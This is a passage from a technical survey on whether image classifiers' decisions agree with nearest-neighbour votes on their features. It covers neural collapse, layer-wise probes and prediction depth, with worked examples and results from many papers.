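The results on attacked images support the same conclusion. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified all of these images, and the vote gave the same wrong label for 99.99% of them. But this is probably an easy case for the vote, because an attack that continues after the label has changed tends to move the image's representation far into the wrong class's region of feature space.

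On CIFAR-100, the vote with k = 100 differed from the ordinary network on 19% of original images, too many to call the two equivalent. Adversarial training also weakened the match on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network was 83.77% accurate and its single nearest neighbour 81.80%, so if their errors were independent they would agree on at most 71.5% of images. They agreed on 76.56%, only 5 points more. For the ordinary network, agreement was 10 points above the corresponding baseline, although there was less room above it.

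Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, measured shared errors directly, but with kernel machines instead of a k-NN vote. A kernel machine adds up weighted similarities to all the training examples. They checked how often the machine and the network misclassified the same input as the same class. With similarity computed from last-layer features, the rate was 0.73 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It was 0.91 for BERT, a language model, on judging whether sentences are grammatical, but that task has only two possible answers, so any two errors on the same sentence match. A weighted sum of dot products with stored features is a linear function of the query's features, so this machine is close to a linear probe. A neighbour vote may therefore reproduce a network's mistakes about as well as a linear probe does, although the figures for the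 two come from different networks and measures.

Engel and colleagues' other results fit the look-up idea less well. Using a similarity based on the network's gradients, they never saw a few training examples dominate the machine's output. The contributions were spread over most of the data, whereas a k-NN vote gives all the weight to k examples. They suspect that rescaling the similarities caused some of this spread, so it may not describe the network itself.

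They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of which a tenth carried a yellow square and a false label, so that the square alone would trigger that label. On test images with the square, the machine built on last-layer features scored 81 percentage points below the network. They also tested a filter that flagged an image when at least three of its five most similar training images carried the square. Its precision was 1.65% with these features and above 99% with each of the other similarity measures. A machine that agrees well with the network on ordinary images can therefore fail badly on inputs that trigger a rule the network has learned.

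Agreement also depends on the layer. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) reports that agreement between the network and the single nearest neighbour rises from the first layer to the last. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) found disagreement on fewer than one input in 10,000 after the softmax, but the coordinates there are the network's class probabilities, so they already contain its decision. *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of a handwritten 9 that a network misread as a 5. Its neighbours are all nines in one hidden layer and a mixture of nines and fives in the next.

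### Softmax probabilities and the labels nearby

A stronger claim is that the neighbours predict the network's probabilities, not just its label. Drory and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, using a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For each test image, they found the K nearest training images in a 256-dimensional layer and compared the share of each label among them with the softmax output. The median chi-square distance between the two was 0.143, which they considered very close.

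Chi-square distance is the sum of (p − q)² / (p + q) over the classes, though some authors halve the total. Half of the test images had a distance above 0.143. If the softmax output puts all its probability on one class, a distance of 0.143 means that about 13% of the neighbours have some other label, or about 25% if the total is halved.

The design also favours a close match, because Drory and colleagues tried values of K from 10 to 300 and kept, for each image, the one that brought the neighbour shares closest to the softmax output. A fair prediction would require choosing K before seeing that output. They also gave no baseline, such as the distance from each softmax output to the average for its predicted class. If most images sit inside a tight group and get a confident label, the neighbour shares and the softmax output will both put nearly everything on one class, and the distance between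 them will be small whether or not the exact neighbours matter.

Their main evidence came from adding wrong labels to the training data. With ten classes and 30% of the labels redrawn at random, a neighbourhood of a single true class should contain about 73% correct labels and 3% of each other class. The networks' softmax outputs roughly matched these proportions. The networks also tolerated scattered errors far better than concentrated ones. On MNIST, accuracy stayed near 100% when 20% of the labels were wrong at random, but fell to about 80% when the same number of errors filled whole regions of feature space. A nearest-neighbour vote would behave the same way, because scattered errors rarely form a local majority.

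Many other classifiers would do the same. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies among inputs the model cannot distinguish, so a well-fitted softmax layer should give about 73% and 3% without looking up any neighbours. Drory and colleagues offer their k-NN formula only as a first-order approximation to a network's accuracy.

To study the effect of wrong labels, Nakkiran and Bansal divided CIFAR-10 into animals and objects and labelled 30% of the training cats as objects. A Wide-ResNet 28-10 that fitted all these labels then classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects. Other animals were largely unaffected, although the labels didn't identify which animals were cats. The best possible classifier would have classified every cat as an animal, because most training cats were labelled that way. Copying the label of the single nearest neighbour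 reproduces the 30%, and Nakkiran and Bansal proved their conjectures for that rule. But decision trees and kernel methods behaved similarly, so the result suggests that the network's decisions depend to some extent on similar examples, but doesn't show that the network looks up its nearest neighbours.

### Averaging in the neighbours' outputs

Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, recomputed decisions with the help of neighbours. The method finds the three training images closest to a query in a hidden layer and forms

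0.88 × (network's output for the query) + 0.12 × (average of its outputs for the three neighbours)

On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, this left the decision unchanged for 98.9% of images with ResNet-34, 99.3% with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 98.8% with MobileNetV3-Large.

These figures provide little evidence about whether neighbours determine the decision, because the network's original output has 88% of the weight. If the outputs are softmax probabilities, the neighbours can change a decision only when the top two classes are within 0.12 / 0.88, or about 0.14, of each other. Decisions with a larger gap would stay the same even if the neighbours were chosen at random. The experiment also does not test a label vote, because it uses the network's outputs for the neighbours rather than their training labels.

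Schneider also reports a more useful test, in which the query's own output gets no weight. With ResNet-10, the neighbours alone had an accuracy of 85.3% on CIFAR-10, against 85.2% for the network, and 58.6% on CIFAR-100, against 57.7%. With VGG-13, another convolutional network, the neighbours did worse than the network, with 79.9% against 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 44.8% against 50.5% on CIFAR-100. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can still disagree on individual images, and any gap in accuracy is the minimum share of images on which they disagree. The VGG-13 network and its neighbours therefore disagreed on at least 5.7% of the CIFAR-100 images. Giving the query's own output 76% of the weight produced an accuracy of 53.6%, better than either alone, so the neighbours corrected some of the network's errors.

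### Vision transformers and other newer networks

Comparisons on newer architectures tend to report only the accuracies of the two classifiers, p and q, so we can calculate only a range for their agreement, from p + q − 1 to 1 minus the difference between p and q. *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared k-NN with a linear classifier on frozen features from networks trained on ImageNet labels. The networks included the convolutional ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them.

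| Network | k-NN accuracy | Linear accuracy | Accuracy of a mixture | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.65% | 76.01% | 76.39% | 48.7% to 96.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.27% | 75.70% | 77.48% | 53.0% to 98.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 80.25% | 79.20% | 80.41% | 59.5% to 99.0% |
| Swin-T | 80.06% | 80.98% | 81.23% | 61.0% to 99.1% |

The mixture is a weighted average of the two classifiers' probabilities. It can gain accuracy only on images where they disagree, because when both give the highest probability to the same class, so does the average. The mixture was more accurate than either classifier in all four cases. This shows that the vote and the linear layer make partly different mistakes on ImageNet, though the gains are too small to show how often. The k-NN vote was also more accurate than the linear classifier for both ViT networks, so the last layer does not always make the best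 use of the features it receives.

*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) describes a network that classifies exploding stars and other short-lived astronomical events by their spectra. A k-NN vote on its 192-dimensional features, with k = 15 and cosine distance, was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the network's own classifier. The training included a loss that pulls examples of the same class together, which favours the vote. With these accuracies, the vote and the classifier could agree on anywhere from 73.4% to 99.8% of examples.

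## Neural collapse: when the decision becomes the nearest class average

A neighbour vote tends to match a network's decision when each class forms a tight group in feature space. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, showed that ordinary training can shrink these groups almost to points. When a network first classifies all its training examples correctly, the cross-entropy loss is still above zero, so the weights keep changing. The penultimate representations then settle into a regular pattern, which Papyan et al. named neural collapse. Once the pattern is complete, the last layer makes the same decisions as the nearest-class-centre rule.

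### The four properties

Suppose there are C classes with equally many training examples. Let μ(c) be the average representation of class c, let μ be the average of all the representations, and let m(c) = μ(c) − μ be the centred average of class c. The matrix M has the centred averages as its columns, and the matrix W has the last layer's weight vectors w(c) as its rows.

| Property | Meaning | Formula |
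|---|---|---|
| NC1 | The spread within each class vanishes | average of ‖h − μ(c)‖² over the examples of class c → 0 |
| NC2 | The centred averages become equally long and evenly spaced | ‖m(c)‖ − ‖m(c′)‖ → 0 and cos(m(c), m(c′)) → −1/(C − 1) |
| NC3 | The weights line up with the centred averages | W/‖W‖ − Mᵀ/‖M‖ → 0 |
| NC4 | The network chooses the class with the nearest average | class with the largest w(c) · h + b(c) → class with the smallest ‖h − μ(c)‖ |

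The value −1/(C − 1) in NC2 is the lowest cosine that all pairs can share. If C unit vectors have the same cosine q between every pair, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)q. This cannot be negative, so q is at least −1/(C − 1). With two classes, the vectors point in opposite directions. With ten, they are 96.4 degrees apart, and with a thousand, they are almost at right angles.

With three classes, the cosine between any two centred averages is −0.5, so they are 120 degrees apart and the arrangement is two-dimensional. If μ is at the origin and the centred averages have length one, we can put cars at (1, 0), ships at (−0.5, 0.87) and planes at (−0.5, −0.87). These points form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1.73. The decision boundaries are three rays from the origin, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, each halfway between two averages. If the weights equal the centred averages,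 the margin of cars over ships at (1, 0) is 1.5 and the weight difference has length 1.73. The safe radius there is 1.5/1.73 = 0.87, half the side of the triangle.

Under full collapse, all the training examples of a class lie at its average, so the k nearest to any query all come from the class with the nearest average, provided k is no larger than the number of examples per class. The k-NN vote, the nearest-class-centre rule and the network then give the same label throughout feature space, even outside the safe radius.

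### Why the two rules coincide

Theorem 2 of Papyan and colleagues proves that NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4 for the best least-squares classifier. This classifier takes the features as fixed and chooses W and b to bring the logits as close as possible, in squared error, to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Webb and Lowe derived its formula in 1990:

W = (1/C) Mᵀ S⁺ and b(c) = 1/C − w(c) · μ

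Here S is the covariance matrix of all the features, which describes how they vary around μ. S⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which inverts S in the directions where the features vary and maps all other directions to zero.

The covariance S is the sum of a part within classes and a part between classes. NC1 makes the part within classes zero. The part between classes is MMᵀ/C, so the factors of C cancel and

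W = Mᵀ (MMᵀ)⁺

NC2 spaces the averages so evenly that MMᵀ stretches every direction they span by the same factor. Its pseudoinverse therefore only rescales M by some number α, which gives W = αMᵀ. Each weight list is now the same multiple of its class's centred average, which is NC3. Substituting this into the formula for a logit gives

z(c) = α m(c) · (h − μ) + 1/C

The squared distance from h to a class average expands to

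‖h − μ(c)‖² = ‖h − μ‖² − 2 m(c) · (h − μ) + ‖m(c)‖²

The term ‖h − μ‖² does not depend on the class, and under NC2, ‖m(c)‖² is the same for every class. Only the dot product m(c) · (h − μ) differs between classes, so the class with the largest dot product has both the largest logit and the smallest distance, which is NC4.

In the example with cars, ships and planes, MMᵀ multiplies every vector by 1.5, so α is 2/3. At the average for cars, the logits are 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 for cars and −1/3 + 1/3 = 0 for the other two classes, which match the targets.

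The networks in the study minimised cross-entropy, not squared error, so Papyan and colleagues proved the same result for the largest-margin classifier, which gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches when the features are fixed and separable. Neither theorem explains why training produces NC1 and NC2.

### What unequal lengths do

NC1 alone does not make the rules agree. Suppose every training example lies exactly at its class average, but the averages are at (2, 0) for cars, (−1, 1) for ships and (−1, −1) for planes. Their overall average is still the origin, but cars are at distance 2 from it and the other classes are at distance 1.41. The least-squares formula gives weights of (1/3, 0), (−1/6, 1/2) and (−1/6, −1/2), with a constant of 1/3 for each class. This classifier still gives every training example a logit of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, but the two rules choose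 different classes for a new image at (0.3, 0.2).

| Class | Logit | Distance to the class average |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.43 | 1.71 |
| Ships | 0.38 | 1.53 |
| Planes | 0.18 | 1.77 |

The linear classifier chooses cars and the nearest-class-centre rule chooses ships. A k-NN vote would also choose ships, because all the training ships lie at the nearest average. A neighbour vote can therefore differ from the network's decision even when the classes are perfectly tight.

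### Evidence from 480 networks

Papyan and colleagues trained three convolutional designs, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, on seven image datasets with equal class sizes. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and applied weight decay. They tried 25 learning rates per design on each of six datasets and ten learning rates per design on ImageNet, for a total of 480 networks. For each of the 21 combinations of design and dataset, they picked the network with the best final test accuracy.

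In these networks, the spread within classes shrank relative to the spread between classes, the class averages approached equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the weights approached the averages. To check NC4, Papyan and colleagues classified test images by the nearest average of the training features and counted how often the network chose a different class. The proportion of disagreements fell towards zero as training continued.

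Accuracy alone guarantees some agreement, so the result means more on hard datasets than on easy ones. Two classifiers with 99.7% accuracy on MNIST must agree on at least 99.4% of the images, but two with 64% accuracy on ImageNet must agree on only 28%.

The table shows test accuracy, in per cent, when training error first reached zero and at the end of training. To allow for mislabelled images, Papyan and colleagues counted 99.6% training accuracy on ImageNet and 99.9% on the other datasets as zero error.

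| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
| STL-10 (ten kinds of object) | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
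| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet it fell by about 1 point for ResNet and 2.7 points for DenseNet, and it also fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100. Papyan and colleagues present better accuracy as a benefit of the terminal phase, but they compared each network only with its own earlier state. Longer training and lower learning rates, rather than collapse, could have produced the gains.

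### Which form of weight decay the optimiser uses

In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) varied the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, across more than 3,900 training runs. Most runs trained one of two small convolutional networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10. The analysis covered the roughly 2,500 runs that reached at least 99% training accuracy.

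Their main finding concerns the difference between coupled and decoupled weight decay. Coupled weight decay adds the gradient of the penalty to the gradient of the loss before the optimiser processes the total. Decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights in a separate step. The difference matters for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient by the recent size of that gradient. Adam uses the coupled form, and its successor AdamW uses the decoupled form.

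Zhao and colleagues tracked the sum of all the classes' weight lists, which they call NC0. The centred averages always sum to zero, so weights that line up with them must also sum to zero. If the sum of the weights stays away from zero, full collapse cannot have occurred.

With SGD, the cross-entropy gradients cancel in this sum because the derivatives with respect to the logits add up to zero. Only weight decay changes the sum, and Zhao and colleagues proved that either form of weight decay shrinks it to zero exponentially.

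They then analysed sign gradient descent, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. With ten classes, the gradients might be −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the other nine. These add up to zero, but their signs add up to 8, so every step pushes the sum the same way. Decoupled weight decay eventually balances this push. They prove that the sum grows to a size proportional to (C − 2)/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay, so it stays away from zero whenever there are more than two classes. Coupled weight decay is added to the gradient before the sign is taken, so it can reverse the sign once the weights are large. With a suitable schedule of shrinking steps, the sum then converges to zero. The paper's overview table swaps the results for the two forms, but the theorems match the experiments. Both proofs fix the features in collapsed positions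 and train only the last layer.

For each optimiser, the next table shows the run that came closest to NC3. Zero would mean complete collapse on every measure.

| Optimiser | NC0 (sum of weights) | NC1 (spread) | NC2 (spacing) | NC3 (alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, coupled | 0.000015 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SGD, decoupled | 0.00015 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Adam | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
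| AdamW | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that neural collapse does not emerge under AdamW. In the AdamW run in the table, the classes were as tight and their averages as evenly spaced as under any other optimiser, but the weights did not line up with the averages. A neighbour vote uses only the features, so it could work just as well in such a network.

The nearest-class-centre rule may still hold too. Zhao and colleagues measured how often the rule agreed with the network on test images, but left this measure out of their main results because NC4 held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the other properties had emerged. So NC1 to NC3 are sufficient for NC4 but not necessary. But much of the agreement may come from high accuracy, since the main experiments used fairly easy datasets.

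In another experiment, on MNIST, they varied the mix of the two forms of weight decay while keeping the total constant. As the coupled share grew, NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, but validation accuracy hardly changed. This is closer to a controlled test than the comparison by Papyan and colleagues, and it shows no sign that fuller collapse improves accuracy.

Collapse can be slow even with coupled weight decay. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained networks with Adam on cross-entropy. Training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the ratio of within-class to between-class spread stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs. Rupa therefore switched to squared error after 200 epochs, which brought the ratio below 0.01 in many of the networks. Too much weight decay also prevented collapse.

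### When collapse is the best solution

Most theory of neural collapse uses the unconstrained features model. It treats the penultimate-layer representations of the training examples as free variables and optimises them together with the last layer. With balanced classes, cross-entropy and weight decay, the best solution is full collapse. But the model ignores the inputs, so it doesn't show whether a real network can map them to collapsed features.

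Two papers address this gap. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, leads to NC1 in a type of three-layer network. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) studies deep networks with residual connections, which add each block's output to its input.

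The argument relies on many small changes adding up to a large one with little weight-decay penalty. To multiply a number by eᵃ, L residual layers can each multiply it by about 1 + a/L. Each layer then needs a weight of only a/L, so the total penalty is proportional to L × (a/L)² = a²/L. This shrinks towards zero as L grows, so a very deep network can move the features almost anywhere with almost no penalty. The best solutions therefore approach those of the unconstrained model, and their distance from full collapse shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√L.

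The proof requires balanced classes and a single correct label for each input. Next-word prediction in language models does not meet the second condition. The proof covers blocks with one weight layer. In blocks with two, the penalty does not vanish as L grows, so the result holds only if weight decay becomes weaker in deeper networks. Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset for which collapse fails without this weakening. When they trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks, the measures of collapse generally improved with depth, as predicted.

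Depth has the opposite effect in a model without residual connections. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) placed several linear layers after the free features and used no weight decay. They proved that full collapse is no longer the best solution when there are at least four classes and two layers between the features and the final layer, or at least six classes and one such layer. Full collapse remains a local optimum, so training can still end there.

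The reason is that a product of many matrices, each with a fixed overall size, is larger when the matrices act in fewer directions. Full collapse of ten classes uses nine directions. A solution with only two produces logits larger by a factor of (9/2)^(L/2), where L is the number of layers after the features, or about 9.5 when L = 3. In the limit of great depth, the best solution among those with equally long features spaces the class averages evenly around a circle. With ten classes, neighbouring averages are then 36 degrees apart, instead of the 96.4 degrees between every pair under full collapse.

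The nearest-class-centre rule would still match the network in this arrangement, because the last step of the proof of Theorem 2 needs only that the averages are equally long and the weights line up with them. But the classes are closer together, so a smaller movement in feature space can change the label. For averages of length one, half the distance between neighbouring classes is 0.31, compared with 0.75 under full collapse.

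Garrod and colleagues also proved that random starting weights in a very wide network make early training move towards full collapse. In tests with a 20-layer ResNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding fully connected layers at the end reduced the number of directions in use, and widening these layers generally increased it. Garrod and colleagues suggest that residual connections help explain why collapse is so common in practice, which fits the result of Súkeník and colleagues.

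### Classes of different sizes

All the results so far assume balanced classes. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, proved that when class sizes differ in the unconstrained model, each class still shrinks to a point but NC2 and NC3 fail. The angles between the class averages depend on how many examples each class has.

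If some classes are much smaller than the others, the averages of the small classes can merge into one point, an effect called minority collapse. For data with only two class sizes, Hong and Ling calculated the exact size ratio at which this happens. Beyond that ratio, neither the network nor a neighbour vote can tell the small classes apart. Hong and Ling also showed that the effect of imbalance fades as all the classes grow in the same proportion, so a small class with many examples is less at risk than one with few.

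Milder imbalance can also make the classifier disagree with the nearest class average, as in the earlier example with averages of unequal length. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, showed that when weight decay is vanishingly weak, the logits of the training examples keep the same symmetrical pattern whatever the class sizes. The correct class leads every rival by the same margin on every example, but the features and weights have uneven lengths and angles. The classifier in the earlier example also had equal margins, and it still disagreed with the nearest average on a new image. For features that cannot be negative, *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) finds class averages at right angles, with lengths that depend on class size.

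A change to the loss can restore the symmetry. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, average the loss within each class and then across classes, which weights each example by one over the size of its class. They proved that the minimum of this loss has all the properties of full collapse, however unbalanced the classes are. Their model fixes every feature and weight vector at length one, so it rules out unequal lengths by assumption. The theorem also does not show that training reaches the minimum.

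### New images do not fully collapse

NC1 describes the training examples, but we usually want to know about new inputs. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse carries over to new images, and even to new classes if the network has learned from many classes. They measure the spread of two classes relative to the distance between their averages:

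V = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between the averages)

They proved that V for new images is at most (V for the training images + B)(1 + A)², where A and B typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples per class. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran reported in 2022 that test images from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 do not collapse.

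These findings are compatible, because new images can be grouped fairly tightly without lying at single points. Test images cannot collapse completely in any network that misclassifies some of them. The CIFAR-10 networks of Papyan and colleagues misclassified 9% to 11% of test images, and none of those images can lie at the average of its true class, because the network would have labelled it correctly there.

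### The loss of detail within a class

When collapse is complete, the neighbours' labels predict the network's output perfectly, but the choice of neighbours within a class is meaningless. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of cars. If they all lie at one point, a new picture of a car is equally far from each of them, so a search for the nearest one returns an arbitrary car. That car may differ from the new one in colour, shape and viewpoint, even if the training set contains a more similar one.

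Real networks do not fully reach this limit, and the small differences that remain can carry information. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as planes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels. The features collapsed into five groups by the usual measures, but within each group the two original classes still formed separate clusters, even after 1,000 epochs.

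Yang and colleagues then split each group in two by clustering, without using the original labels. A linear probe trained on these ten clusters reached 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. They matched clusters to classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy, but this only determines which class name each cluster gets.

Less detail survived when Yang and colleagues used the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, which combine classes more alike than planes and dogs. Bicycles were mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, although buses and trains remained separate from the bicycles and motorcycles. The result also depended on the network. DenseNet kept the finer clusters of the merged CIFAR-10 classes, but VGG did not.

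Even where the detail survives, a neighbour search may miss it. Suppose that, after training with planes and dogs merged under one label, one training plane is at (1, 0.01) and one training dog is at (0.99, −0.01), and that only the second coordinate separates the two kinds of image. A new picture of a plane, less tightly collapsed than the training images, is at (0.8, 0.01). Its second coordinate matches the training plane's, but it is 0.200 from the plane and 0.191 from the dog, so its nearest neighbour is the dog. A linear probe on the second coordinate would classify it correctly.

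## Probing layer by layer: where the decision forms

Neural collapse describes the penultimate layer late in training. A decision could form many layers earlier. To find out where, researchers fit a probe to each layer and record how well the probe predicts the label.

### Linear probes

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear probe on every layer without letting the probes affect the network. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a high error reflects the features more than chance in training.

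One study probed ResNet-50 on ImageNet after each of its 16 residual blocks. The probe's error on validation images fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. To keep the probes small, the study averaged each channel (the output of one filter) over all positions in the image. This gave the probes 256 numbers per image in the first blocks and 2,048 in the last. The larger inputs don't fully explain the drop in error, because error also fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks with 1,024 channels, and it rose slightly, from 76% to 77%, when the number of channels increased from 512 to 1,024.

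A flat boundary can separate the classes more easily in later layers, even though those layers hold no more information about the class. Each block computes its output from the previous block's output, so it can lose information about the image but cannot add any. Training directly optimizes this separation only at the last layer, and Alain and Bengio were surprised at how steadily it improved through the earlier layers too.

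Some of the improvement occurs without training. In a small convolutional network with random weights, the probe error on MNIST fell from 8% to 2%. A fair way to measure what training adds would therefore be to compare each layer with the same layer of an untrained network.

Probes can also reveal a fault that does not show up in the loss. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers with a shortcut around the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half.

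*Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) found that probes on intermediate layers of VGG-19 and a vision transformer tended to be more accurate on CIFAR-10 than probes on the final layer. It used kernel probes, which can follow curved boundaries, so the accuracy of linear probes could still rise steadily with depth.

### Flat boundaries and local clusters

A linear probe can give no weight to directions that do not help to separate the classes, but in a k-NN probe every direction counts towards the distance. A k-NN probe therefore tests whether examples of a class lie close together, rather than whether they lie on one side of a boundary.

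Suppose a layer puts four training cats at (0, 0), (1, 0), (10, 0) and (11, 0), and four training dogs at (5, 1), (6, 1), (15, 1) and (16, 1). The second coordinate alone separates the classes, so the linear probe places its boundary at 0.5 on that coordinate and classifies a new image at (5.5, 0) as a cat. The image's two nearest neighbours are dogs, at distance 1.12, and the next nearest are cats, at 4.5, so a k-NN vote with k = 3 returns dog.

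The k-NN probe does better than a linear probe if the cats form tight groups around (0, 0) and (10, 10) and the dogs around (0, 10) and (10, 0). A neighbour vote classifies all four groups correctly, while no straight line can classify more than three correctly.

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur report a large disagreement between linear and k-NN probes of VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. The linear probe separated the entire training set after the first convolution, but the k-NN probe was less accurate until the later layers had gathered the classes into clusters. The first convolution turns each picture into 65,536 numbers, which is more than the number of training pictures (50,000). With that many dimensions, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, so we can learn little about the layer from the probe's perfect score on the training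 set.

### Prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues used k-NN probes to estimate how early in its layers a network reaches its answer for a given image. They took a vote among the 30 nearest training examples at the input, after selected hidden layers and after the softmax. The prediction depth is the earliest of these points at which the vote, and every later vote, matches the network's final label.

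Take an image that the network labels as a bird, with these votes:

| Layer | 0 (input) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (softmax) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | ship | plane | bird | plane | bird | bird | bird | bird |

The prediction depth is 4. The vote for bird at layer 2 doesn't count, because the vote switches back to plane at layer 3. If the picture shows a plane, the depth is still 4, since the definition depends on the network's label, not the true one. An image with eight votes for bird would have depth 0.

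Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet18, VGG16 and a perceptron with seven hidden layers on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FashionMNIST and SVHN. For each of these 12 combinations, they trained 250 networks and held out a random tenth of the images each time, so about 25 networks had not trained on any given image. They also trained 25 networks per combination on the full training set, for a total of 3,300 networks.

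Average depth in ResNet18 was lowest on FashionMNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, roughly the expected order of difficulty. An image's depth stayed fairly stable after retraining with a new random seed or changing the architecture. Depths agreed more closely between the two convolutional networks than between VGG16 and the perceptron, so depth depends partly on the image and partly on the type of network.

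### Early decisions, consistency and margins

Images with a low prediction depth were more likely to get the right label, but depth was more tightly linked to how consistently different networks labelled an image. For each held-out image, Baldock and colleagues measured the share of networks that gave it the most common label. The lowest share at each depth fell roughly linearly as depth increased. Nearly all networks agreed on images with a low depth, while the label of an image with a high depth often changed with the random seed and the choice of training images. The depth measured in a single ResNet18 also predicted how well 24 others would agree.

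Different networks can give the same wrong label. Small garden birds were easy for ResNet18 to classify, but for birds flying against a blue sky it tended to settle on "plane" in its early layers. A low depth is therefore good evidence that a retrained network would give the same label, but weaker evidence that the label is right.

Images with greater depth also tended to have smaller margins. Across 25 VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average depth of a test image had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of its margin over the runner-up class. The correlation was −0.69 for the estimated distance in pixel space to the nearest decision boundary. This estimate is the margin divided by the length of its gradient with respect to the image. It has the same form as the safe radius, with the gradient in place of the weight difference, but is approximate because the network is not linear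 in the pixels.

To test whether small margins lead to late clustering, Baldock and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from deer with a loss that gives no gradient once an image is on the correct side of the decision boundary. They used a very small learning rate and computed each gradient on the whole training set. The average margin dropped from 16 to 0.0002, and the training images formed class clusters only in the last layers. But accuracy also dropped, from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the late clustering could be due to poor training in general rather than small margins.

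On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the nearest-neighbour vote at the fourth layer of ResNet18 was right 98% of the time, compared with 25% for the full network. This gap reflects how the researchers chose the images, which had a low depth when in the training set and a high depth when held out. A low depth in training means that the early votes already matched the image's given label, so the selection favoured the early vote. Nobody could make the same selection for a new image without knowing its label.

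### How mislabelled images change sides

Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and trained VGG16 until it fitted them. In the earlier layers, the neighbours of a mislabelled picture tended to vote for its true class, but the vote moved to the false label in the later layers. This fits the finding of Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes that memorisation appears only in the last layers.

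Nearest-neighbour votes in the early layers could recover the true class because scattered false labels rarely form a majority among a picture's neighbours. To produce the false label, the later layers must have moved the mislabelled picture away from the pictures it resembles.

The network's own predictions followed a similar sequence during training. The network first assigned the mislabelled pictures to their true classes and only later learned the false labels. More generally, its predictions settled early in training for images with a low prediction depth.

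Later studies applied a similar measure to other kinds of model, replacing the neighbour vote with the class or answer predicted at each layer. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) tracked the predicted class through 24 layers of models for tabular data, and found that most predictions settled early but more than a quarter did not. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) tracked the predicted answer through the layers of language models that answer questions.

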